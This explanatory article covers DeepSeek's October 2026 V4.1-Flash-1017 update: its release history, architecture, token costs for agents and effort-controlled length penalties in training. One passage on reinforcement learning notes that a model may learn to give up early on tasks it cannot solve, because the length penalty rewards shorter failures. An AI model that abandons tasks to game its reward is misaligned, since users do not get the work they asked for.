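# DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017: the October 2026 update to DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash model

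## What is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, and what did DeepSeek change?

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 is a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. It reads text and images and writes text, including code. DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, China, that became widely known in 2025 for a low-cost chatbot, released the model on October 17, 2026, the date indicated by the last four digits of its name. The model (the October version, or 1017) updates V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek released on September 10 (the September version).

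On October 17 DeepSeek switched its website, mobile app and API to the new model. The API (application programming interface) lets other people's software send requests to the model for a usage-based fee. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), customers call the October version the same way as the September one, at the same prices. DeepSeek also published the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The weights are under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, change and sell them as long as the copyright notice stays with them.

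In *Wish-Driven Programming Made Real*, its announcement of the October version, DeepSeek (2026) claimed "stronger benchmark performance, faster task completion, and shorter outputs" than the previous version. It called this a "Pareto improvement in performance and cost", a term from economics for a change that makes at least one measure better and none worse. Read strictly, this is a strong claim, since a model can improve on average but still do some tasks more slowly or less well. In the change log, DeepSeek went further and described a new "Pareto optimum", which would mean that no available alternative does as well for less money or better for the same money.

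The model card, the description that accompanies the weights, is more modest. It calls the release a "minor update" that makes outputs shorter and tasks quicker to finish. Riley (2026), who quotes the card in *DeepSeek releases updated V4.1-Flash model it says completes tasks faster*, notes that DeepSeek gave no figure for either change.

The announcement's title refers to "wish-style" programming, another ability DeepSeek wanted to show. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 新版本发布* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese site DoNews, describes this as producing a working result from a minimal prompt and hardly any reference material. DeepSeek's demonstrations include a 3D model of the Forbidden City, a racing game that runs in a web browser and a recreation of the video game Portal 2. DeepSeek chose these examples itself, so they show what the model can do at its best but not how often it succeeds.

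### Why the length of an output matters

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often pieces of words. A short, common word is usually one token, and a long, rare word is usually several. To write, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation with the longer text. All the tokens it generates count as output tokens. With V4.1-Flash, a large part of the output can be reasoning tokens, in which the model works through the problem before it answers. The reasoning effort setting, from 1 to 100, controls how thoroughly it does this.

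Reasoning tokens use up time and money whether or not anyone reads them. vLLM is a widely used open-source program for running language models, and its guide *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* warns that reasoning can also use up a short output limit and leave the answer empty. This can happen at the model's default effort of 50, and users may mistake it for a broken model.

Running a model has two phases. In prefill the model processes the input, many tokens at a time. In decode it generates the output, and there each token has to wait for the ones before it. Waiting time is therefore roughly

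time ≈ prefill time + (output tokens ÷ tokens generated per second) + time spent waiting for tools.

The bill has a similar form:

price = cached input × its rate + fresh input × its rate + output × its rate.

Cached input is text that the provider has recently processed and whose intermediate results it has kept, so the model doesn't have to process it from scratch. An output token costs 4 times as much as a fresh input token and 200 times as much as a cached one, at the rates Franzen (2026) reported in September in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*.

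These sums hardly matter for a single question in a chat window, but they do for agents, which are models that work through a task over many steps, calling tools and reading the results. TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities* (2026) describes the kind of work DeepSeek had in mind: the agent plans a project, writes code, calls tools and repeats until something works. At each step the model receives the record of the task so far, so it may read far more old text than new, as Franzen points out.

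In a hypothetical task, an agent takes 40 steps and writes 1,000 tokens at each, so generating all 40,000 tokens takes 400 seconds at 100 tokens a second. Writing a quarter less at each step cuts this to 30,000 tokens and 300 seconds. It can also reduce input, because the text from each step may be fed back to the model at every later step. If all of it is, the model processes 1,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 39) = 780,000 tokens of its own earlier output over the whole task, or 585,000 in the shorter version. Taking fewer steps would also reduce output and this repeated input. If all the repeated input comes from the cache, 780,000 tokens cost as much as 3,900 output tokens, so most of the saving comes from output. If none does, they cost as much as 195,000 output tokens, and the repeated input makes up most of the bill.

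An agent that gives up early costs little but is of little use, so developers consider the cost per task, the total price of all tokens used in attempting a task, alongside a measure of success. The usual measure is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. For agents, the score is often Pass@1, the share of tasks the model solves in a single attempt, averaged over attempts if there are several.

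An agent's score also depends on its harness, the software that gives the model instructions, tools and memory. It controls, for example, which files the model can open and how much of a long error message it sees. DataNorth's *DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* lists DeepSeek's own results for the September version on DeepSWE v1.1, a software engineering benchmark. The model scored 74.2 with a harness called mini-SWE and 65.6 with OpenAI's Codex. That difference of nearly nine points is larger than many gaps between competing models, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which harness was used.

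### Release history

The October version was DeepSeek's fifth main release in the V4 line in just under six months.

| Date (2026) | Release | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| April 24 | V4 preview | A new generation in two sizes, V4-Pro and the cheaper V4-Flash |
| July 31 | V4-Flash-0731 | New post-training for V4-Flash, with the same architecture and size |
| August 13 | V4-Pro, general release | The finished V4-Pro on the app, website and API |
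| September 10 | V4.1-Flash | A new architecture with built-in image understanding |
| October 17 | V4.1-Flash-1017 | New weights for V4.1-Flash |

Muller (2026), in *China's DeepSeek launches preview of new AI model*, described the April preview as the company's long-awaited next generation. The July release is the closest precedent for October. In July, DeepSeek kept V4-Flash's design and redid only the post-training, the later stage of training that uses examples and rewards to shape how a model answers and acts. That was enough for the small model to outperform the larger V4-Pro on independent tests, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

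The September release was a much larger change. DeepSeek (2026) introduced V4.1-Flash as the smallest model in a new architecture family, with 552 billion parameters, and reported better results than its flagship, V4-Pro. It retired V4-Flash at the same time but kept V4-Pro available on the API after September 14 because users asked for it. The change log runs to November 13 and lists no Flash model newer than 1017.

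DeepSeek has long put dates in the names of its updates. Its change log includes DeepSeek-V2-0517 from May 2024 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 from May 2025. R1-0528 scored 87.5 on the mathematics test AIME 2025, up from 70.0 for the original R1, but DeepSeek warned that it might use more tokens on complex reasoning tasks. Three months later, the company advertised V3.1 as reaching its answers in significantly less time than R1-0528. It now claims that 1017 combines both kinds of improvement, with higher accuracy and shorter reasoning in a single model.

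Competition is one reason for the pace. *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026), a Bloomberg story in the Deccan Chronicle, describes the update as part of DeepSeek's competition with Anthropic and OpenAI in the United States and with Moonshot and Z.ai in China.

### What stayed the same

vLLM lists the September and October versions of V4.1-Flash as 0909 and 1017. It reports that they share the same architecture, configuration file, tokenizer and prompt encoding, and only the weights differ. Both sets of files are public, so anyone can compare them.

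The architecture specifies how many layers the model has, what each layer does and the order in which they run. The configuration file records the model's dimensions, such as the 40 layers of V4.1-Flash. The tokenizer splits text into tokens. The prompt encoding combines the user's messages, the tool descriptions and the effort setting into the single text that the model reads.

A language model is a function f(x; θ) that uses weights θ to compute a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far, x. The architecture determines f, and training determines θ. In October DeepSeek kept f and replaced θ, so the model now performs the same operations on the same input with different weights, and produces different probabilities. A slightly higher probability of ending the reasoning at a given point, or of running a test before editing a file, is enough to change how an agent goes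 about a task.

The new weights take up as much memory as the old ones, about 511 gigabytes on disk, and each token requires essentially the same amount of calculation. So if tasks finish sooner on the same hardware, the main reason must be that the model writes fewer tokens, takes fewer steps or spends less time waiting for tools. However, V4.1-Flash speeds up generation with a small add-on module that predicts several tokens ahead. The new weights could make those predictions right more or less often, which would change the number of tokens generated per second. DeepSeek's own service could also have become faster for reasons unrelated to the model, such as more or better-organized servers.

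The October model uses the same tokenizer as the September one, which makes the claim of shorter outputs easier to test. A given text has the same number of tokens in both, so any drop in the count means that the model wrote less or worded things differently. Companies sometimes change the tokenizer between models, and then token counts can't be compared directly because the same text is split into a different number of tokens.

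DeepSeek's September technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes the September version. Its description of the architecture also applies to the October version, which has the same architecture. Its account of the training may not, because the October version's new weights come from further training. DeepSeek's October announcement gave one specific detail about that training, that it used "reinforcement learning with self-feedback" to improve the building of complete projects. For V4-Flash-0731, the company said that it redid only the post-training. The change-log entry for 1017 doesn't say this, but DeepSeek probably did something similar, since the October version came five weeks after the September one and has the same design.

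The weights are also open, meaning that anyone may download and run them. TechNode notes that the October release includes inference code, which runs the model, and deployment instructions. A company can use the release to run 1017 on its own machines or train it further, but not to reconstruct how DeepSeek got from the September weights to the October ones, because that would also require the training data and training code.

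On the same day, DeepSeek also updated its own harness, DeepSeek Harness, and advised users to install version 0.2.1-rc.1 or later for the best results with 1017. According to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Rolls Out Faster, Cheaper AI Model, Opens Search Tools to Developers*, the company had also optimized the model for that harness during training. A user who upgraded both and saw tasks finish sooner could not tell how much of the gain came from the new weights. To find out, they would need to run the old and new weights in the same version of the harness, at the same reasoning effort.

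## Why is each token cheap and fast to process?

DeepSeek's October update aimed to reduce the number of tokens a task takes. The computation and memory needed for each token depend mostly on the architecture, which both versions share, so the architecture cannot explain the October gains. The partial exception is DSpark, the add-on module that predicts several tokens ahead.

V4.1-Flash is a Transformer, like almost all large language models. It represents each token as 5,120 numbers and passes them through 40 layers. In each layer, a step called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. The feed-forward networks hold nearly all the parameters. Attention takes more computation as the text grows, because there are more earlier tokens to use.

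### Mixture of experts

The usual way to reduce the computation a large model needs is to use only part of it for each token. V4.1-Flash does this with a mixture of experts. In each layer, the feed-forward network consists of 385 smaller networks, called experts. One shared expert processes every token. A router, a small learned scoring function, selects 6 of the other 384 for each token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score.

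According to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, each expert has three matrices of 5,120 × 2,304 numbers, or about 35.4 million parameters. With 385 experts in each of 40 layers, the experts hold 385 × 40 × 35.4 million ≈ 545 billion parameters. That is almost all of the model's 552-billion-parameter backbone, which excludes DSpark and the Engram memory tables. An output token uses only 7 experts per layer, or 7 × 40 × 35.4 million ≈ 10 billion expert parameters. Attention and the other parts bring the total to the 16 billion active parameters that DeepSeek reports, about 3% of the backbone.

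Memory use doesn't shrink in the same way, because the next token may need any of the experts, so all of them have to stay loaded. The server also has to read an expert's weights from memory before using them, which takes about as long for one token as for many. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Looping Deeper Without Growing the KV Cache* that a server needs many simultaneous requests to share this reading time. Each request also needs its own memory, so a server can handle more requests at once if the model stores less for each.

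V4-Flash, the model that V4.1-Flash replaced, had 284 billion parameters and used 13 billion for every token. V4.1-Flash uses slightly more for each output token, so its savings over V4-Flash come from the input and from attention.

### The Causal Encoder-Decoder

In attention, the model computes three lists of numbers for each token, called the query, key and value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and averages their values, giving the most weight to the tokens whose keys match best. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, so the server keeps them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them.

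V4.1-Flash uses attention at two ranges. Local attention, which DeepSeek calls sliding-window attention (SWA), covers only the latest 128 tokens and runs in all 40 layers. Global attention covers the whole text, up to a million tokens, and runs in every layer except the first two.

Normally each layer computes keys and values from its own state, so every input token has to go through nearly the whole model before the answer can begin. The Causal Encoder-Decoder (CED) avoids about half of this work. The first 20 layers form the encoder and the last 20 the decoder. The decoder's global keys and values all come from the encoder's final state:

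C_l = H_20 × W_l^KV and Z_l = H_20 × W_l^Z, for decoder layers l = 21 to 40.

H_20 is the state of the tokens after layer 20, C_l contains the key-value entries for layer l, and the two W matrices are learned weights. Z_l contains the weights for merging neighboring entries, which shortens the cache. An ordinary Transformer would use H_l, the state at layer l, instead of H_20, so it would have to compute all the layers in between.

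During prefill, the model runs most input tokens through only the encoder, which uses 8 billion active parameters. The last 128 input tokens also go through the decoder to fill its local caches. Each output token uses 16 billion active parameters because it has to go through all 40 layers, the last of which predicts the next token.

Suppose an agent opens files totaling 100,000 tokens, none of them cached. A common rule of thumb is that a model performs two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. With 8 billion active parameters, reading the files takes 2 × 8 billion × 100,000 = 1.6 quadrillion operations, compared with 3.2 quadrillion with 16 billion. Running the last 128 tokens through the decoder adds about 0.1%. The rule leaves out the comparisons between tokens in attention, so the total is only approximately half.

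The time saved is smaller than that. Leng and colleagues ran V4.1-Flash on Nvidia H200 processors and made the decoder process the whole prompt. Prefill then took 1.32 times as long for a 512-token prompt and 1.75 times as long for one of about 65,000 tokens. Skipping the decoder therefore saves about a quarter of the prefill time on the short prompt and 43% on the long one. It saves no time on cached input or on output, so a task with a short prompt and long reasoning hardly benefits.

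The decoder may lose information because it sees distant text only as the encoder left it. DeepSeek reports that performance stayed comparable to a baseline. Leng and colleagues trained models with 90 million to 340 million parameters from scratch, and those with a CED predicted text slightly better than ordinary Transformers. On a recall test using texts whose second half repeats the first 1,024 tokens, the CED models did worse at the two smaller sizes, and the differences shrank at the largest. All these models had a context of only 2,048 tokens, so the results may not apply to V4.1-Flash with a context of a million tokens.

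### Compressed Sparse Attention 2

CED saves computation but doesn't by itself shrink the KV cache. Each decoder layer still has its own weights for keys and values, so it has its own entries to store (Tirmazi, 2026, *Context Compaction for World Models*). Compressed Sparse Attention 2 (CSA2) shrinks the cache by letting layers share entries.

CSA2 also limits how much of the cache each token reads. A small component called the indexer scores the stored entries against the current token and selects the best 512. Attention then uses only these and the local window. DeepSeek assigned each layer one of three fixed modes:

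- **Full:** the layer creates its own global entries and runs the indexer on them.
- **Reindex:** the layer uses the entries of an earlier layer but runs its own indexer to make a new selection.
- **Reuse:** the layer takes both the entries and the selection from earlier layers.

In every mode, each layer computes its own queries, local keys and local values, so two layers can get different information from the same 512 entries.

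| Layers | Global attention | Tokens per stored entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | None | – |
| 3–20 (encoder) | Three groups of six: one Full, five Reuse | 2 |
| 21–24 (decoder) | One Full, three Reuse | 1 |
| 25–40 (decoder) | Four groups of four: one Reindex, three Reuse | No new entries |

Only 4 of the 40 layers create global entries, and 8 run an indexer. Most of the decoder's indexers search only part of the text. The first decoder layer scores every position and marks up to 2,048 promising blocks of 8 positions each. The Reindex layers search only those blocks, which contain at most 16,384 positions, or less than 2% of a million-token text. By DeepSeek's count, the computation for one output token grows by only a quarter when the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million.

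An indexer can fail to select an important entry, such as an instruction from half a million tokens earlier, and the layers that reuse its selection then miss the entry too. If the first decoder layer leaves the entry out of the marked blocks, no later decoder layer can select it.

### A KV cache of 890 bytes per token

V4.1-Flash stores its global keys and values as 4-bit numbers. Each entry has 512 numbers, which take up 256 bytes, plus an 8-bit scaling factor for every 16 numbers, which adds 32 bytes. The indexer's key takes another 68 bytes, for a total of 356. Leng and colleagues calculate that each of the three Full layers in the encoder stores half an entry per token, and the one in the decoder stores a whole entry. That makes 3 × ½ + 1 = 2.5 entries, or 2.5 × 356 = 890 bytes, per token.

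A million-token context therefore needs about 0.89 GB of global KV cache. V4-Flash needed roughly four times as much, according to DeepSeek. Leng and colleagues calculate that the 0.89 GB would rise to 10.3 GB if all 38 layers with global attention stored their own entries. The local caches take additional memory, but their size doesn't grow with the length of the text.

Four bits can represent only 16 codes, so the rounding is coarse. DeepSeek applied the same rounding during post-training, which let the weights adapt to it, and reports only a marginal loss of performance. It kept the local cache at 8 bits because that cache is more sensitive to rounding. The rounding reduces storage and data transfer but not computation, because the server converts the entries back to a more precise format before calculating with them.

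Other software may not achieve the full saving. Leng and colleagues used a version of SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, that stored keys and values in 8- and 16-bit formats. The cache therefore took 1,630 bytes per token, or 1.63 GB for a million tokens.

### SWA Bounded Replay

A KV cache is also useful after a request ends, because an agent's next request usually begins with the same text. DeepSeek keeps the global entries on solid-state drives or in ordinary server memory for at least 72 hours. In V4, the local keys and values took up nearly half of this long-term cache, though a session needs them only for minutes. With V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek moved them to a small short-term pool, which roughly halves the long-term cache. The global entries also take a quarter of the space they did in V4-Flash, so the long-term cache is about an eighth of its previous size.

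If the local data have expired when a request arrives, the server has to rebuild them. Each layer attends to the previous 128 tokens, whose states depend on another 128 tokens in the layer below, so an exact rebuild over 40 layers would mean reprocessing 40 × 128 = 5,120 tokens. SWA Bounded Replay reprocesses only the last 128 and leaves out local attention to anything earlier. DeepSeek uses the same shortcut for the decoder's local caches at the end of every prefill, because it never stores those caches between requests.

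Because the rebuilt states are approximate, the same conversation can produce slightly different internal states for new text, depending on where the cached part ended. DeepSeek says the effect on response quality is negligible but gives no figures. It simulated the decoder's replay during post-training so that the model could adapt.

*Shared Global KV with Layer-Specific Local History* (Xian, 2026) proves that an exact method for this kind of decoder can process a shorter stretch of text from layer to layer without changing the result. For a 20-layer decoder, the paper's formula gives about 26,700 key-value computations, counting one per token per layer, while Bounded Replay needs 20 × 128 = 2,560. The exact method takes about ten times as much work, which is noticeable when the user has added only a short message to a long cached conversation.

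### Engram memory

Part of a language model's work is recall, such as recognizing a name or completing a set phrase. A Transformer normally uses several layers of computation for this. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian et al., 2026) proposed a module called Engram, which uses less computation by looking up short sequences of tokens in large tables. V4.1-Flash has 196 billion Engram parameters, divided between layers 2 and 15.

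At each of these layers, the model takes the last two, three and four tokens, ignoring differences such as capitalization. Eight hash functions, which turn any input into a number in a fixed range, convert each sequence into eight row numbers. The model fetches these 24 rows of 256 numbers each, combines them into one vector, and multiplies it by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how well the rows fit the context. It then adds the result to the token's state. Across the two layers, each token uses 48 of about 770 million rows, so the tables add very little computation.

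The gate is necessary because unrelated phrases can share a row. *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from V4.1-Flash. In the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", the gate is 0.035 at the word "The" but between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers".

Cheng and colleagues trained two 27-billion-parameter models with the same computation per token, one with experts only and one with both experts and Engram. The model with Engram scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU, a test of knowledge, and 5.0 points higher on BBH, a test of reasoning. Cheng and colleagues attribute the gain in reasoning to the early layers no longer having to reconstruct fixed phrases. The best results came from giving Engram 20–25% of the parameters that are inactive for any one token. In V4.1-Flash, Engram's share is about 27%.

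Engram's tables take up 189 GiB, or 40% of the model's files, but they don't have to be on the GPU. The row numbers depend only on the tokens, so a server can fetch the rows from ordinary memory before the layer needs them. Cheng and colleagues found that this slowed processing by less than 3% with a 100-billion-parameter table.

The tables also store much of the model's factual knowledge. When Chen and colleagues set them to zero, V4.1-Flash lost 36.8 of its 52.4 points on PopQA, a set of questions about little-known people and things. Its answers were still well formed but factually wrong. Compressing the tables to about one bit per number lowered the score by 3.9 points overall, by 6.2 points on the least popular quarter of subjects and by 1.5 on the most popular. Someone who compresses the tables to save memory could easily miss the drop, because the errors are mostly in obscure facts.

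### DSpark

Because decoding produces one token at a time, much of the hardware's capacity goes unused. When the server isn't busy, checking several proposed tokens takes only slightly longer than generating one. Speculative decoding takes advantage of this, and DSpark is DeepSeek's version of it.

A small draft model proposes the next five tokens. V4.1-Flash computes its own probabilities for them in a single pass, then checks them from left to right, accepting each with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the probability V4.1-Flash gives the token and q is the draft model's. At the first rejection, it replaces the rejected token with its own choice and discards the rest of the draft. This rule leaves the probabilities of the output exactly as they would be without drafting, as Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *DSpark*. Drafting therefore speeds up generation without making the answers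 worse or, on average, shorter.

The gain depends on how many tokens each round produces:

time per token = (time to draft + time to check) ÷ tokens gained per round.

vLLM's guide includes a speed benchmark that assumes 3.51 tokens per round. If a round took 1.3 times as long as generating a single token normally, a made-up figure, the model would write 3.51 ÷ 1.3 = 2.7 times as fast.

DSpark computes most of the draft for all five positions at once, which is fast but can produce mismatched tokens. For example, if both "of course" and "no problem" would fit, it might produce "of problem". A small extra component prevents many of these mismatches by adjusting each token to the one before it. Another component estimates how likely each token is to pass the check. When the server is busy, a scheduler uses these estimates to leave out tokens that will probably fail, since checking them would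 take capacity from other users.

Cheng and colleagues tested DSpark with V4-Flash on live traffic. Each user's text appeared 60–85% faster than with DeepSeek's previous drafting method, at the same total throughput. The gain varies with the task, because drafts of code pass the model's check more often than drafts of open-ended chat.

DeepSeek continues to train DSpark alongside the main model during post-training, so that the drafts keep matching the model's own choices.

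### Base-model results and known limitations

DeepSeek compared the base models of V4.1-Flash, V4-Flash and V4-Pro, as they were after pre-training on large amounts of data and before post-training. The results therefore describe the starting point for both the September and the October version. Of the 16 text benchmarks, these show the range:

| Benchmark | What it tests | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | V4.1-Flash |
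|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 68.3 | 73.5 | 74.1 |
| SimpleQA Verified | Short factual questions | 30.1 | 55.2 | 42.3 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 69.5 | 76.8 | 79.4 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 57.4 | 64.5 | 61.1 |
| MGSM | Math problems in several languages | 85.7 | 84.4 | 80.2 |
| LongBench-V2 | Long documents | 44.7 | 51.5 | 45.2 |

DeepSeek calls the new base model "fully on par with its predecessors". That is a fair comparison with V4-Flash, which the new model beats on 11 of the 16 benchmarks. It beats V4-Pro on only 4, but V4-Pro has about three times as many parameters, both in total and active for each output token. The largest gaps are in factual recall and long documents. In DeepSeek's tests on internal documents and code, V4.1-Flash predicted the text best in every category. DeepSeek changed the training data as well as the architecture,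 so these results can't be used to measure the effect of the architecture alone.

In the technical report, DeepSeek acknowledges that it hasn't fully established where the new design fails. It found no systematic loss of ability in its own tests, but warns that selection errors in CSA2 and the approximate states from Bounded Replay could still cause failures in situations it didn't test. It plans more tests of retrieval from long contexts and of requests that resume from a cache, since long agent tasks rely on both.

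## How is the model trained to use fewer tokens?

Post-training can teach a base model to solve problems in few tokens, which nothing in pre-training encourages. DeepSeek's technical report describes how this worked for the September version.

Training had three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempted tasks, and the training software adjusted the model's weights according to how well it did. In on-policy distillation, it learned from other models. DeepSeek used established algorithms for all three stages and attributes essentially all of the model's gains to larger, more varied and more easily checked training tasks. The effort setting comes from the reinforcement learning stage.

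### Reinforcement learning

The model attempts the same task several times, and a program gives each attempt a score, called the reward. A simple reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training software then changes the model's weights to make the tokens in the better attempts more probable and those in the worse attempts less probable. This method requires a way to check the result, but no example solutions.

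DeepSeek trained V4-Flash with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, which, as *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* explains, favors outputs that score well relative to others. V4.1-Flash also learned from groups of attempts. Each attempt has an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average:

A_j = r_j − average(r).

Training pushes the model harder toward attempts with larger advantages. If two of four attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of +0.5 and each failure gets −0.5. If all four succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

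DeepSeek trained the model on a range of tradeoffs between correctness and length, and lets the user choose one. A reward for correctness alone doesn't penalize extra tokens, so if checking an answer a third time makes success even slightly more likely, training will make third checks more common. A fixed length penalty would discourage this, but it would apply the same tradeoff to every task, which may make responses too brief for a hard proof and too long for a simple question.

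### The effort setting and the length penalty

The user sets the reasoning effort, b. The software writes this number at the start of the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message, with a note that higher values mean more thorough reasoning. According to vLLM, it does this only on the first turn of a conversation. The number affects the output only because the model has learned how to respond to it, and it doesn't impose a limit on tokens.

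To teach this, DeepSeek had the model answer each training task several times at each of a few effort values. It deducted a length penalty from every reward:

penalty = min{C_max, k(b) × ℓ / L_norm}.

Here ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, L_norm is a reference length and C_max is the largest possible deduction. The coefficient k(b) sets the price of reasoning at effort b:

k(b) = k0 × exp(−(b − b_min) / τ).

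The price is k0 at the lowest training effort, b_min, and falls to about 37% of its previous value each time the effort rises by τ. DeepSeek gives these formulas without the values it used. For illustration, let k0 = 0.2, b_min = 25, τ = 25, L_norm = 10,000 and C_max = 0.5. The penalties are then:

| Reasoning tokens | Effort 25 | Effort 50 | Effort 75 | Effort 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
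| 20,000 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 40,000 | 0.50 (cap) | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

Suppose the model answers a question four times at effort 25. Two answers are correct, one using 5,000 tokens and the other 20,000, and two are wrong, with the same two lengths. With 1 point for a correct answer, the rewards are 0.9, 0.6, −0.1 and −0.4, and the average is 0.25. The short correct answer has an advantage of +0.65 and the long one +0.35, so training clearly favors the short one. At effort 100, the same two answers get +0.51 and +0.49, so length makes almost no difference.

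DeepSeek compares answers only with others at the same effort. In the example, a correct answer of 20,000 tokens earns 0.6 at effort 25 and 0.98 at effort 100. If both were in one group, the one at effort 25 would look worse only because of the effort number in its prompt, which the model doesn't choose.

With these values, a correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one, because the cap on the penalty leaves a correct answer with at least 0.5 points however long it is. But once the penalty reaches the cap, it no longer discourages further reasoning. At effort 25, this happens after 25,000 tokens.

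The penalty applies only to reasoning tokens, but users pay for all output. An agent could think briefly before each step and still cost the user a lot by taking many steps or writing long files.

### Why the price falls exponentially

An appendix to the technical report gives a simplified argument for the exponential formula. Let p(ℓ) be the probability that the model has solved a given problem after ℓ reasoning tokens. As long as the penalty is below its cap, the best length is the one that maximizes

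p(ℓ) − k(b) × ℓ / L_norm.

At that length, one more token adds exactly as much to the probability of success as it costs:

p′(ℓ) = k(b) / L_norm.

DeepSeek then assumes that the benefit of another token shrinks exponentially as reasoning continues, so that p′(ℓ) ≈ a × exp(−ℓ / s). The number a is the benefit of the very first tokens, and s measures how slowly the benefit fades. Both depend on the problem. Setting the two expressions for p′(ℓ) equal and taking logarithms gives the preferred length:

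ℓ*(b) ≈ s × [ln(a × L_norm) − ln k0 + (b − b_min) / τ].

The effort b now appears only in the last term, and linearly, so each additional point of effort adds the same number of reasoning tokens, s / τ. That makes the setting predictable for users.

With the same made-up constants, the best length for a problem with a = 0.0001 and s = 8,000 is about 12,900 tokens at effort 25. It grows by 8,000 tokens with every 25 points of effort, reaching about 36,900 at effort 100. If the token penalty instead fell linearly from 0.2 to 0.01, the three steps would add about 3,000, 5,000 and 16,000 tokens, so most of the increase would come between effort 75 and 100.

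Accuracy gains shrink as the model uses more tokens. If the model can't solve this problem without reasoning, its chance of success is 64% at effort 25, 74% at 50, 78% at 75 and 79% at 100, so the last 8,000 tokens add only about one percentage point.

The slope s / τ also implies that effort should lengthen reasoning most on problems where the benefit fades slowly, probably the hard ones. This fits DeepSeek's measurements of average response length at effort 25 and 100. On the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition for high school students, the average grew from 4,600 to 11,400 tokens, or about 90 tokens per point of effort. On MathArena Apex, a much harder set of competition problems, it grew from 29,100 to 86,100, or about 760 tokens per point.

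DeepSeek presents the derivation as a local approximation and doesn't claim that measured lengths must rise in a straight line. The instruction in the prompt may change how the model reasons as well as how long it reasons, agent tasks differ in their number of steps, and the derivation fails once the penalty reaches its cap. It also assumes that benefits fade exponentially, which DeepSeek doesn't test.

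### What more tokens buy

DeepSeek ran the September model at effort values from 25 to 100:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Effort 25 | Effort 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight benchmarks | Mathematics, science, knowledge and code | 67.1% | 76.3% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Software engineering by agents | 66.0% | 74.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line tasks by agents | 82.4% | 90.6% |

These gains of eight or nine points required about 2.5 times as many output tokens. The average of the eight benchmarks is a misleading guide to ordinary use, because MathArena Apex alone accounts for more than half of the gain. The score on Apex rose from 25.3% to 65.6%, while scores rose by 1.3 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 2.6 points on the programming test LiveCodeBench. The average gain on the other seven benchmarks was just under five points.

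Effort settings of 60 to 80 kept most of the maximum setting's accuracy while using less than half as many tokens. The last step to 100 made agent runs 1.6 to 1.8 times as long but improved results only marginally. DeepSeek recommends the maximum only for the hardest tasks.

These numbers don't fit the even spacing that the derivation predicts. If maximum effort uses 2.5 times as many tokens as effort 25, then effort 25 uses about 40% of the maximum. Effort levels from 60 to 80 use less than 50%. Output therefore grows slowly over most of the scale and then at least doubles near the top. Lowering the effort from 100 to 75 saves far more tokens than lowering it from 75 to 50.

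For agents, the effect of the effort setting also depends on the harness. DeepSeek tested the setting on the two agent benchmarks with three harnesses: Claude Code, mini-SWE and its own DeepSeek Harness in a minimal mode. Higher effort always produced more output, but in most of the six combinations of benchmark and harness, the success rate leveled off or dipped at some intermediate settings. On DeepSWE, Claude Code used relatively few extra tokens at higher effort and improved the least, while DeepSeek Harness started with the lowest success rate, improved the most and used the most extra tokens. An effort value that works well in one harness may therefore be a poor choice in another.

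The effort setting lets the user save tokens by giving up some accuracy, or gain accuracy by using more tokens. The Pareto improvement DeepSeek claims for October requires the model to reach the same accuracy with fewer tokens. Other parts of post-training can produce this kind of improvement.

### Other training that affects length

Each of DeepSeek's training tasks for agents has a problem, an environment to work in and a system for checking the result. DeepSeek trained its model to build such tasks, and rewarded it for making them difficult and free of serious flaws. The coding tasks were based on hard sessions from employees and outside partners, and on popular public GitHub projects.

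Several agents turn this material into tasks. One picks a starting point in a project and designs a change, along with tests for it. Some tests should fail before the change and pass after it, and others should pass both before and after. Another agent installs the software in an isolated environment and removes traces of the solution. Several more attempt the task, and an inspector reads their attempts for errors and loopholes. A repair agent then fixes the problems and adjusts tests that are too easy or too hard.

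The effect of the length penalty within a group of attempts depends on the task's difficulty. If every attempt succeeds, the attempts differ only in length, and training favors the shortest, which usefully removes reasoning the model didn't need. If every attempt fails, training also favors the shortest, and the model may learn to give up early. From tasks it solves only some of the time, the model learns which reasoning helps enough to justify the tokens.

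DeepSeek also ran reinforcement learning several times, in different harnesses and configurations, and merged the resulting models into one, which became the starting point for the next round. (The simplest way to merge models is to average their weights.) DeepSeek says that this improved both task performance and token efficiency.

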